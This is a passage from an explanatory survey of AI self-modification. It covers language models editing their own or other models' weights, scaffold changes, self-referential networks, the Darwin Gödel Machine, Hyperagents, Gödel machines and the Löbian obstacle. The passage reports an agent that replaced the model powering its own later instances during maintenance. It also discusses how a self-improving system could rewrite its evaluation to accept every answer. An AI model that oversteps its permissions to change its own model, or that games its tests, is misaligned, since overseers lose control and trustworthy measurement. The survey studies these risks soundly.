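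At each turn the model writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads its weights and replaces some of them. It can answer practice problems with the old weights, the edited weights or both. It can also read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A session allows 200 runs of code and 20 runs of the model itself. The surrounding software blocks edits to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole matrix. The model's instructions are to make an edit that clearly reduces the failure without lowering accuracy, or no edit if it can't find one, so a withdrawal is a proper outcome.

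In that first session, one unfinished answer repeated the same four sentences, starting with "The final answer is 6", until it hit the limit. The model found that the hidden states during this answer returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It compared them with the hidden states of an answer that had finished, treated the difference as the direction of the loop, and removed half of that direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked itself but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, and the model withdrew it.

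For the next session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens. Tests ran faster, so the model could do 15 of them instead of 5. Its edits to late layers mostly made things worse. It then moved to layer 8 and averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, which gave it a better estimate of the direction between them. The edit it submitted was

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

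where W is a matrix through which the layer writes its output and u is the direction, scaled to length one. If the matrix used to write 10 units along u, it now writes 9.5, and whatever it writes at right angles to u stays the same.

In the model's own tests, on 39 practice problems, this edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On the 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each and the full token limit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. This gain is small, but it passes the significance test that Fan and colleagues had fixed in advance (p = 0.038). A smaller gain on new problems isn't surprising, because the model had used the practice set to find the edit, and a token limit four times as long leaves fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

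The edit that gained 6.6 points came from a later series of eight sessions with an additional check. Before the model submits an edit, the surrounding software tests it once on practice problems that the session cannot see, and the model then decides what to do. Five sessions ended in withdrawal, and the other three produced edits that gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by the outlet's automated newsroom, adds that the 0.5-point gain was not significant and that two sessions before these eight submitted nothing. The best edit only added 0.5 to the time-step bias, which helps set how quickly a layer's memory of earlier text fades, in every layer that has one.

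Fan and colleagues emphasize that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. However, each session started from the original weights, so the gains don't accumulate, and three unrelated gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The individual gains of 4.0 and 6.6 are much stronger evidence, since each was measured on problems the model had never seen and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

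The gains also seem to come mostly from letting the model finish reasoning it could already do, rather than from teaching it more mathematics. On one of the unseen problems, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model stopped and gave the right answer. Overall, fewer answers ran out of tokens with the best edit.

Unlike in SEAL, the model here evaluates a change before adopting it. It proposes an edit, runs the edited version, scores the result by the standard the model was given, and decides whether to keep the edit. This is close to the realistic agent's calculation, except that the model uses experiments where the realistic agent has perfect foresight.

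The evidence comes from a single team. The Rio Times reported that the preprint had not been peer-reviewed and that the newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026, ten days after the preprint appeared.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest model failed in nine out of ten of its code runs. It never ran itself and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

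The 4-billion-parameter model got further but made its edits by guessing, often by adding random noise. In all 17 of its paired tests, the original weights solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited ones solved none. It kept adding edits anyway until it had changed 240 of its matrices and vectors, and withdrew them all only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests couldn't show a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

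These results are weaker evidence that the ability emerges with scale than Fan and colleagues suggest. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model did not improve itself either, because it withdrew its edit. It succeeded only under conditions that the smaller models never had. Each smaller model also completed only one session on its own weights. The sessions do show a difference in how the models used evidence, with the largest one dropping edits that failed a fair test.

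A separate experiment gives a better comparison because it used a deliberate fault and set the same limits for every model size. In a copy of each model, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of that matrix's weights. The damaged copy of the largest model solved none of 200 unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model was told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, not where or how.

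The model spent several attempts on the wrong layers. Then it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model capped the weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and in 19 others it suspected, and the copy then solved 33.0% of the problems. The 19 others were healthy, and the copy would have solved 55.0% if the model had applied the same cap only to the damaged matrix.

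The new values were uncorrelated with the ones the noise had destroyed. They were small enough not to drown out the rest of the network, which was sufficient to restore abilities the model had not tested. The model found the repair using only text problems, yet the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the original's score. The Python session did not block access to files, so Fan and colleagues checked the code the models had run and found that none of it had opened the undamaged weights.

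All three smaller models left their copies at zero. The 9-billion model's code printed the spread of every matrix of the relevant kind, and the damaged one stood out by a factor of eight, but its output included no comment on this. The fault was deliberately large because noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread had left the largest model about as accurate as before. Noise large enough to break the model is easy to find by looking for outliers. A fault that breaks a model without producing extreme values might be much harder to repair.

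The undamaged model did all the reasoning in the repair. Fan and colleagues compare the repair to a physician who falls ill and treats himself, but it is closer to a healthy physician treating his twin. By the definition used so far, the repair changed another system with the same design, and only the sessions on the model's own weights count as self-modification.

### One model editing another

An experiment from the same month, involving two unrelated models, shows the difference more clearly. In a blog post of 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) gives the details. Astra read the small model's weights and its answers to practice problems, and traced the small model's endless repetition to a direction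 in two layers. It then changed 131,072 parameters (0.016% of the total). The share of answers on the MATH-500 test that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Neither model modified itself. Astra's edit was an action on its environment and left Astra's own weights and policy unchanged. The small model got new weights, but not through its own actions. Astra could also have ruined the small model without damaging its own ability to notice and correct the mistake. An agent that has already installed a bad edit in itself has to use the damaged weights to find the problem, so it matters that the models in Fan and colleagues' sessions kept their old weights until the end.

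The MIT group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in repetition, and got no significant improvement. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* explains that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could remove. This limit may also apply to the self-editing results, since those gains came from the same Qwen3.5 family and largely from fixing the same kind of repetition. So far, the experiments support the claim that language models can find and remove a local fault in a network's weights, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could give itself an ability it lacks.

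In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, thinks Astra's skill probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments in which people made similar edits. If so, the skill may not extend far beyond faults that people already know how to fix.

### The model and the program around it

Most language-model agents consist of more than a set of weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe such an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) inside a "scaffold", the program that supplies its prompts, stores its memory, gives it tools and controls the order of its steps. They sort self-improvement methods into those that change the model's parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ and those that keep θ fixed and change the scaffold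 from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁.

Suppose an assistant keeps getting the conversion from miles to kilometres wrong. Further training might fix this by changing its weights. The assistant could also write the conversion factor into its standing instructions or add a calculator to its tools, and either would fix the mistake without changing any weights. Ren and colleagues describe such changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, since one can delete a line of instructions. Changes to the model are slower but more stable, and they benefit many tasks. SEAL and the weight-editing sessions change the model, while the rules that Gallego's models wrote for themselves change the scaffold.

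The scaffold does not match any one of the four targets. If the agent is the network alone, a rewritten prompt is just a different input. If the agent includes the program, a stored prompt has the same role as parameters, although it is text, because it helps determine how the agent responds to its present input. A new tool is more like a new body, since it changes what the network's outputs can do in the world. Ren and colleagues similarly write that changes to the scaffold reshape what the agent effectively observes and what its actions mean.

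The weight-editing sessions also depended heavily on a scaffold. Fan and colleagues stress that the edited model needs no special program to benefit from its new weights. But people wrote the software that loaded the weights, ran the paired tests, enforced the limits and evaluated the submitted edit, and the model could not change that software through its edits. A model's ability to change its own parameters therefore depends partly on what the program around it allows.

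An agent with wider permissions may gain access to its own model through ordinary work on that program. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported that an agent doing software maintenance had replaced the model that also powered its later instances.

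## Changing the learning rule

Two agents can have identical weights and still learn differently, because the learning rule U is a procedure and not one of the stored numbers. The smallest example is a model with a single weight, f(x) = w × x, where w = 1. Gradient descent changes the weight after each lesson by

new w = w + η × (target − f(x)) × x

where the learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step. Suppose one copy of the model has a learning rate of 0 and another has 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no test question separates them. Nor does a look at their weights, which would at least have revealed the difference between (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) in the two-weight model.

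Now both copies receive the same lesson again and again, that for the input 1 the output should have been 2.

| Lessons so far | Output with η = 0 | Output with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1 | about 1.65 |

The two copies begin to behave differently after the first lesson that contradicts their output. A lesson with a target of 1 confirms that output, so the error is zero and both weights stay the same. Before any lesson, the copies have the same current behaviour map and face the same decision problem from the same position. Their policies over histories already differ, though, because the copies act differently after any history that contains a correction.

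Which copy is better off depends on the lessons to come. If the right answer is 2 from now on, and each step adds a loss of ½(f − 2)² with a discount factor of 0.9, the copy that never learns has a total discounted loss of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. The other copy's error shrinks by a tenth with each lesson, so its loss is multiplied by 0.81 each time, and its discounted total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.81), or about 1.8. If instead the right answer is still 1 and the lessons are noise, half of them giving a target of 0 and half a target of 2, the copy with a learning rate of 0 stays exactly right, while the other eventually fluctuates around the right answer, typically about 0.23 away from it.

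An agent therefore can't judge a new learning rule by comparing answers today. The paired tests in which Fan and colleagues' model compared its old and edited weights would show no difference between these two copies. A useful test has to include some learning, from lessons that resemble the ones the agent will get later. If the agent expects no more feedback, it has no reason to prefer one learning rule to another.

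### The regress

An agent can adjust its own learning rate. One recipe multiplies η by 1.5 when two errors in a row have the same sign and halves it when the signs differ. On the lessons above, η would go from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.225, and the output after three lessons would be about 1.41 instead of 1.27. The recipe itself stays fixed, and to adjust its numbers the agent would need a further recipe with numbers of its own.

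A rule U computes new parameters, a higher rule M computes a new U, and nothing computes a new M. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyperagents* that adding a meta-meta system only moves the problem up a level and leads to an infinite regress. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, encounter the same problem with neural networks that program other neural networks. One can add another programmer on top, as some of the same researchers did in 2021, but the top programmer always has fixed weights.

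The regress depends partly on what counts as a parameter. If η counts as one, then θ consists of w and η together, and the learning rule is the fixed recipe that updates both. The same agent can therefore be described as changing its learning rule or as merely learning. Its policy over histories is the same under both descriptions, because the recipe, the starting values and the experience so far determine everything it does. The policy itself would change if something replaced the recipe in a way that the recipe did not provide for.

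The top of the tower of rules and whatever executes the rules might each have to stay fixed. An agent could remove the top by letting a rule apply to itself, which turns the tower into a loop. But a rule stored in memory does nothing until something executes it, even if it applies to itself. An agent could rewrite its Python interpreter, but a processor would have to run the new one, and a robot that rebuilt its processor would still depend on the laws of physics.

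### Networks that can rewrite all their weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a loop in two short papers from 1993, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* and *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. Every connection in his network has a binary address. With 1,000 connections, an address needs 10 bits. One group of 10 units points at a connection, and that connection's current weight then appears at a special input, so the network can read itself. A second group points at a connection to change, and one more unit gives the size of the change, Δ:

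new w = w + Δ × g(squared distance between the connection's address and the address on the pointing units)

The function g is 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so normally only one weight changes at a time. The network also receives its errors as inputs. The connections that feed the pointing units have addresses like all the others, so the network can change the weights that control how it changes itself. Schmidhuber concluded that it can in principle also change how it makes those changes, and so on, "essentially without theoretical limits".

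A network with random weights would make random changes to itself, though, so Schmidhuber used gradient descent to find good initial weights. After each training sequence, the method adjusts the initial weights, at a constant learning rate, to reduce the total error. It has to track how every initial weight affects every current weight, which takes a trillion numbers for a million connections. Schmidhuber also expected it to get stuck often in poor solutions. The papers are thought experiments, and he left experimental tests for later.

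The wiring, the addresses, the function g and the formula for writing a weight are all "hard-wired", in Schmidhuber's word. The measure of error and the outer gradient descent are also fixed. The network can learn many ways to use its writing formula, but it can't replace it.

The 2022 network of Irie and colleagues changes a whole matrix at once instead of one weight. The matrix W takes an input x and produces four results together:

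y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

Here y is the ordinary output, which goes on to the rest of the network. The list k (the "key") determines which part of the matrix will change, and q (the "query") determines where the new content comes from. The number β sets the learning rate. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The matrix then processes k and q as if they were inputs,

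v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

and updates itself:

new W = W + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function σ maps β into the range from 0 to 1. The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, giving a table of changes with the same shape as W.

This is the matrix form of the one-weight rule from the start of the section. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) identify φ(k) as the training input, v as the target, σ(β) as the learning rate and v̄ as the matrix's current output for that input. The matrix computes the input, target and learning rate from x, whereas people supply them in ordinary training.

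Suppose W has two columns, φ(k) is (1, 0) and φ(q) is (0, 1). (φ only gets close to such values, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) Then v̄ is the first column and v is the second, and the update moves the first column towards the second. If σ(β) is 0.5, it moves halfway. One row of W produces β. If that row was (0, 2), the update changes it to (1, 2). An input that picks out the first column used to give β = 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, but now gives β = 1 and a learning rate of about 0.73, so the update has changed the learning rate for later updates.

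Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, explain why such a network needs something like the ⊗ operation. A layer of 100 units that all connect to one another has 10,000 weights but only 100 outputs at a time, so it has to use each output many times and can't give every weight an independent new value. A single update can therefore make only a restricted kind of change, and larger rewrites take many steps.

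Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, W₀. While the network runs, every entry of W may change, but the four equations and the functions φ and σ stay fixed. In the game experiments, W also resets to W₀ at the end of each episode, and the layers that process the image have ordinary weights that don't change during play.

### How much the loop adds

Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, an earlier design in which a fixed matrix programs a changing one. DeltaNet's learning rule is learned during training and cannot change while the network runs, so the comparison comes close to isolating the benefit of changing the rule.

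| Test | DeltaNet | Self-modifying matrix |
|---|---|---|
| New image classes, five examples each (Mini-ImageNet) | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet after a sudden switch from handwritten characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Unseen levels of six video games (normalised score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The loop brings no advantage on a single kind of task. It helps a little when the task switches partway through, as one would expect of a changeable rule. In the games, the difference of 1.4 is smaller than the spread of either result (1.7 and 1.8). The same network without self-modification scored 15.3, so most of the benefit seems to come from having weights that change during play at all. The full version's four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix, also stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 in the games, so it changed its learning rule rather little, although it could have changed it a great deal.

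How the network modifies itself depends on the outer training. In the later work by Irie and colleagues, a network that learned one set of image classes and then another tended to forget the first, because the training of W₀ had not rewarded retention. They added a term to the training objective for accuracy on the earlier tasks. Gradient descent then found a starting matrix whose self-modifications preserved old skills, and the network outperformed hand-designed learning algorithms for the purpose on a standard test of learning digits in stages. The rule the network follows as it runs changed because people changed an objective outside the network. Irie and colleagues had warned in 2022 that nothing guarantees that a network's self-modifications will keep serving the objective it was trained for.

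Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that letting a network modify its own weights adds nothing to what it can represent. For any self-referential network, a network with fixed weights and enough memory can give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The fixed-weight network stores the self-referential network's weights in its memory as data and computes their updates there. The two networks have the same policy over histories, so whether a network counts as changing its learning rule depends on whether one looks at its weights or its memory.

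Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried to do without the outer gradient descent. Their method starts from random self-modifying networks, runs them, adds each modified version to a pool, and gives more running time to the versions that earn more reward. On a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, the method found the right behaviour after about 40 rounds of modification and selection. Random changes to the weights worked equally well. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than the random changes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this to mean that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour. The experiments are small, and people still chose the update equation and the rule that allocates running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that selection rule is itself a minimal optimizer.

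### Searching for a rule from outside

A more direct way to get a better learning rule is to search for one and then install it. According to Ren and colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed in 1991 that one can give a learning rule adjustable parameters and optimize them.

DiscoRL does this for reinforcement learning on a large scale. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in Nature in 2025, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. In algorithms such as Q-learning, a formula computes the targets that an agent moves its estimates towards. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, computes them instead. Many agents learned from these targets in many environments, and gradient descent adjusted the meta-network to increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule beat every existing rule on the standard set of Atari games and outperformed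 several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

The search changes the learning rule, but the researchers fixed the reward that counts as success, the kinds of target the meta-network can produce and the method that trains it. Each gradient update takes effect without a separate step to approve or reject the new rule. After the search, the meta-network stays frozen and new agents learn by it. Zhang and colleagues cite DiscoRL among systems in which agents modify their own weights or learning dynamics. DiscoRL is evidence that machines can find better learning rules, but it is not self-modification in the strict sense, because the outer search changes the rule and no agent does so by an action.

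### Programs that edit the program that improves them

In an older line of work, the improvement procedure is a program that the system can edit. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO represented its problem-solving rules of thumb as code, which it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and decided which rules to keep, removing unproductive ones by hand.

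The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark to make that decision. It is named after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and test each change instead. Their agent is a Python program that uses a language model to fix and extend software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one. The agent receives the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. This creates a new agent, which then attempts the benchmark.

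The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. The system discards an agent that has broken its own editing tools, because it cannot repair itself. The system later picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, with a preference for those that have few offspring so far. Admitting agents that score worse than their parents turned out to be useful, because in the main run the line that led to the best agent twice passed through such an agent.

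The model's weights never change, so there is no learning rule in the usual sense, from old θ to new θ. The benchmark and the rules for the archive and for picking parents also stay fixed. But the agent's code has a role similar to that of θ, and the procedure that turns old code and test results into new code has the role of U. The agent's own editing tool is part of that procedure. At first the tool could only show or replace whole files. One modification let it view selected lines and replace single passages, which helps with both benchmark tasks and the next self-modification.

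After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages. To test whether a better U contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version improved early on and then levelled off. As in the test that gives lessons to the copies with learning rates 0 and 0.1, the two systems start out identical and differ only in how they respond to what they find out.

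The SWE-bench figure needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues chose the Verified subset because human reviewers had filtered it to keep only solvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the subset and said it no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026.

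Memorised solutions and faulty tests distort the rise from 20% to 50% less than the 50% itself, because they affect both the first agent and the last, which used the same language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The last agent's better tools might still have made it easier to reproduce a memorised solution. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%, although its search never used Polyglot tasks. Another problem is that the headline scores include tasks that were used to guide the search. In the separate search on Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used this way and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

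### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only to the extent that self-improvement takes the same skill as its task. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not make the agent better at editing code. The system also has a fixed step, written by people specifically for coding, that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents*, a paper with the same first author, makes that step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code.

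Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks in the same run: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported the median on test tasks not used in the search.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
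| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers had the wrong format, so some of the 0.710 comes from learning the right format. Hyperagents did significantly better than the version whose meta agent could not change, though with only five runs each the evidence can't be very strong. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant. The ability to edit the improver seems to have replaced the work of adapting it to each task by hand, but it did not clearly produce better results than manual adaptation. On coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine needed no adaptation, the two systems performed about equally well, with Hyperagents scoring 26.7% on Polyglot.

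A transfer experiment tests the learning rule more directly. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and had them build agents for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Within 50 rounds, the best agent's median improvement was zero with the original meta agent, whereas the transferred meta agents achieved large improvements. The task agents from their old runs were transferred too, which might have given them a head start, but a further test indicated that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agents. Among other things, the meta agents had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance from round to round. This is good evidence that a system changed its improvement procedure for the better and that the change was not specific to one task.

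This result is not evidence that the process speeds up. The language model, the evaluation and (in the main experiments) the choice of parents all stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, reaches the same conclusion about the field as a whole. Systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them.

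### An agent inside the training run

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, the underlying network stays frozen. In a November 2026 blog post, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?*, the AI company doubleAI claims to have made the network's training modifiable too. The post describes an agent that watches a network during training, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent's main method is to write small programs and insert them into the network as extra layers. It ranks candidate programs by how well they meet the need it has measured and inserts the best one. Gradient descent still trains everything else, including how much the network relies on each inserted program.

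doubleAI reports that a network that had learned classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes solved 33% of problems at the sizes in between, and that inserting layers raised this to 79%. In that experiment, an agent modified a different network, as GPT-6 Astra did when it edited a small Qwen model. doubleAI also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash modify itself, and reports that its accuracy on two student maths competitions from 2026 rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have only a few dozen problems between them, so this is a difference of a handful of problems. The gain came from a layer that reads the model's hidden states. That is a change of architecture, so the figures don't show what a model gains by rewriting its own update rule, which the agent was also permitted to do. doubleAI itself speaks of "early signs".

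| System | What may change | What stays fixed | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's network (1993) | every weight | wiring, writing formula, error measure | gradient descent on the initial weights |
| Self-modifying matrix (2022) | every entry of W during an episode | update equations, image layers | gradient descent on W₀ |
| DiscoRL | the targets agents learn from | reward, kinds of target, training method | gradient descent on the meta-network |
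| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | language model, archive rules, benchmark | an entry test, then selection by score |
| Hyperagents | the agent's code and its improver | language model, evaluation, usually the choice of parents | selection by score |
| doubleAI's agent | data, objective, update rule, architecture | the overall goal, which people set | the agent's own ranking of candidates |

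Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change its evaluation too. That would bring back the problem of the hedonistic robot, which judges a new goal by that same goal. If a hyperagent could rewrite the test for paper review, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to make the test accept every answer, and all its descendants would inherit that test. With a fixed test, a bad change to the improver wastes some rounds, but its descendants score poorly and lose influence. However, a fixed test also keeps its faults. SWE-bench Verified probably rejected some correct repairs while the Darwin Gödel Machine was running, and the agents could not have fixed this by editing their own code.

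## Judging a change before making it

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes each change in a copy and then tests it, so if an edit is bad, only the copy is discarded. An agent without a spare copy has to judge the change beforehand. Everitt and colleagues assume that their realistic agent can predict what its changed self would do, which lets it make this judgment.

That assumption is hardest to meet when the change would make the agent more capable. Suppose the delivery robot is considering a better route planner. If the robot could work out every route the new planner would pick, it could already drive those routes and wouldn't need the planner. So the robot has to judge the planner without knowing most of the routes it would pick. It can try to prove that all of them share some property, or test a sample and estimate how the rest will turn out.

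### A machine that proves its rewrites useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out the approach by proof. The machine's program, p, contains a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for a proof that rewriting p would pay. The proofs start from axioms that people write into p. These cover:

- the hardware: how each instruction changes the machine's memory
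- rewards and costs: for instance, that a certain input is worth 3 points
- the environment: what the machine may assume about the world's responses
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation
- the starting state of the memory, including p itself
- the utility function, normally the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life.

A description of p inside p isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

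The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They have only six instructions for building a proof, such as "add an axiom" and "apply a rule of inference", and none of these can insert a false step if the axioms are true. One instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The searcher works in phases and assigns each small program w a probability P(w), with shorter programs more probable. In phase i, program w gets 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If P(w) is 1/8 and the program needs 100 steps to write its proof, it fails in phase 9, when it gets 64, and succeeds in phase 10, when it gets 128. The ten phases together take at most 2,046 steps. In general, the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best program w needs, and the constant is roughly 1/P(w). For a program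 of 100 instructions, each drawn from ten possibilities, 1/P(w) is 10¹⁰⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will avoid such constants by rewriting its searcher early on, but it has to find the first proof with its original searcher.

Before any rewrite, the machine must prove a "target theorem":

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running p at time t)

If it finds a proof with enough time left before t, it hands control to the new program, which may replace all of p, including the proof searcher.

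The right-hand side includes the value of rewrites the machine might find later, because a machine that keeps running p also keeps searching. Suppose a rewrite A would let the delivery robot make 50% more deliveries, which is worth 15, but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher is about to find a rewrite B that doubles deliveries, waiting one step for it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The target theorem for A would then be false, because it requires 15 to be more than 19. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is the general result that whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later.

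This also makes target theorems harder to prove. Even if B doesn't exist, a proof in favour of A has to show that nothing worth waiting for will turn up. (A version of A that leaves the searcher running would be easier to justify.)

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch, because the machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He plays this down by arguing that humans could not do much without a proof either. But the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its benchmark scores without proving anything, so people and programs can evidently find improvements that nobody knows how to prove.

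Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. But his conclusion needs them to be true, since consistent axioms can still imply false statements. If the axioms describe the building wrongly, the robot may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In Schmidhuber's design, a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, which he counts among the design's most important features. The machine would therefore have to prove something about a successor that itself acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They looked for agents that would approve successors like themselves, as one tile fits next to another of the same shape, and found that a theorem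 of the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle.

Let T be a set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent set of axioms of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

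Now suppose the delivery robot performs an action b only after proving in T that b is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but has a faster processor and so finds longer proofs. The robot's reasoning goes like this:

1. The successor will perform b only if it has proved in T that b is safe.
2. So if the successor performs b, then T proves that b is safe.
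3. So b is safe.

The last step needs the principle "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b, because the robot doesn't know which actions the successor will choose. But by Löb's theorem, if T proved the principle for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including throwing the parcels down the stairs, so its axioms would be useless. With sensible axioms, the robot can't approve a successor that is better than itself only in thinking faster, which looks like the easiest kind of successor to approve.

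The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. One of Schmidhuber's easy cases is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The extra speed helps only if the searcher will use it well, and one use is finding further rewrites, which the machine will make because it has proved them useful. The machine can't assume in general that such proofs are right. It may still be able to prove particular rewrites useful if they leave little for the successor to decide.

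### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair gives each successor weaker axioms. T₁ consists of a base system T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because no system in the series includes this principle about itself. A robot that starts with T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five rewrites, the robot uses T₀ and can approve no further successors. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, even as the hardware improves.

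Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a variant in which the number of remaining levels is an unspecified constant, κ (kappa), instead of 5. All the robots can then run essentially the same program, since none of their programs specifies how many levels remain. However, the guarantee is weaker and covers only some finite, unspecified number of steps ahead.

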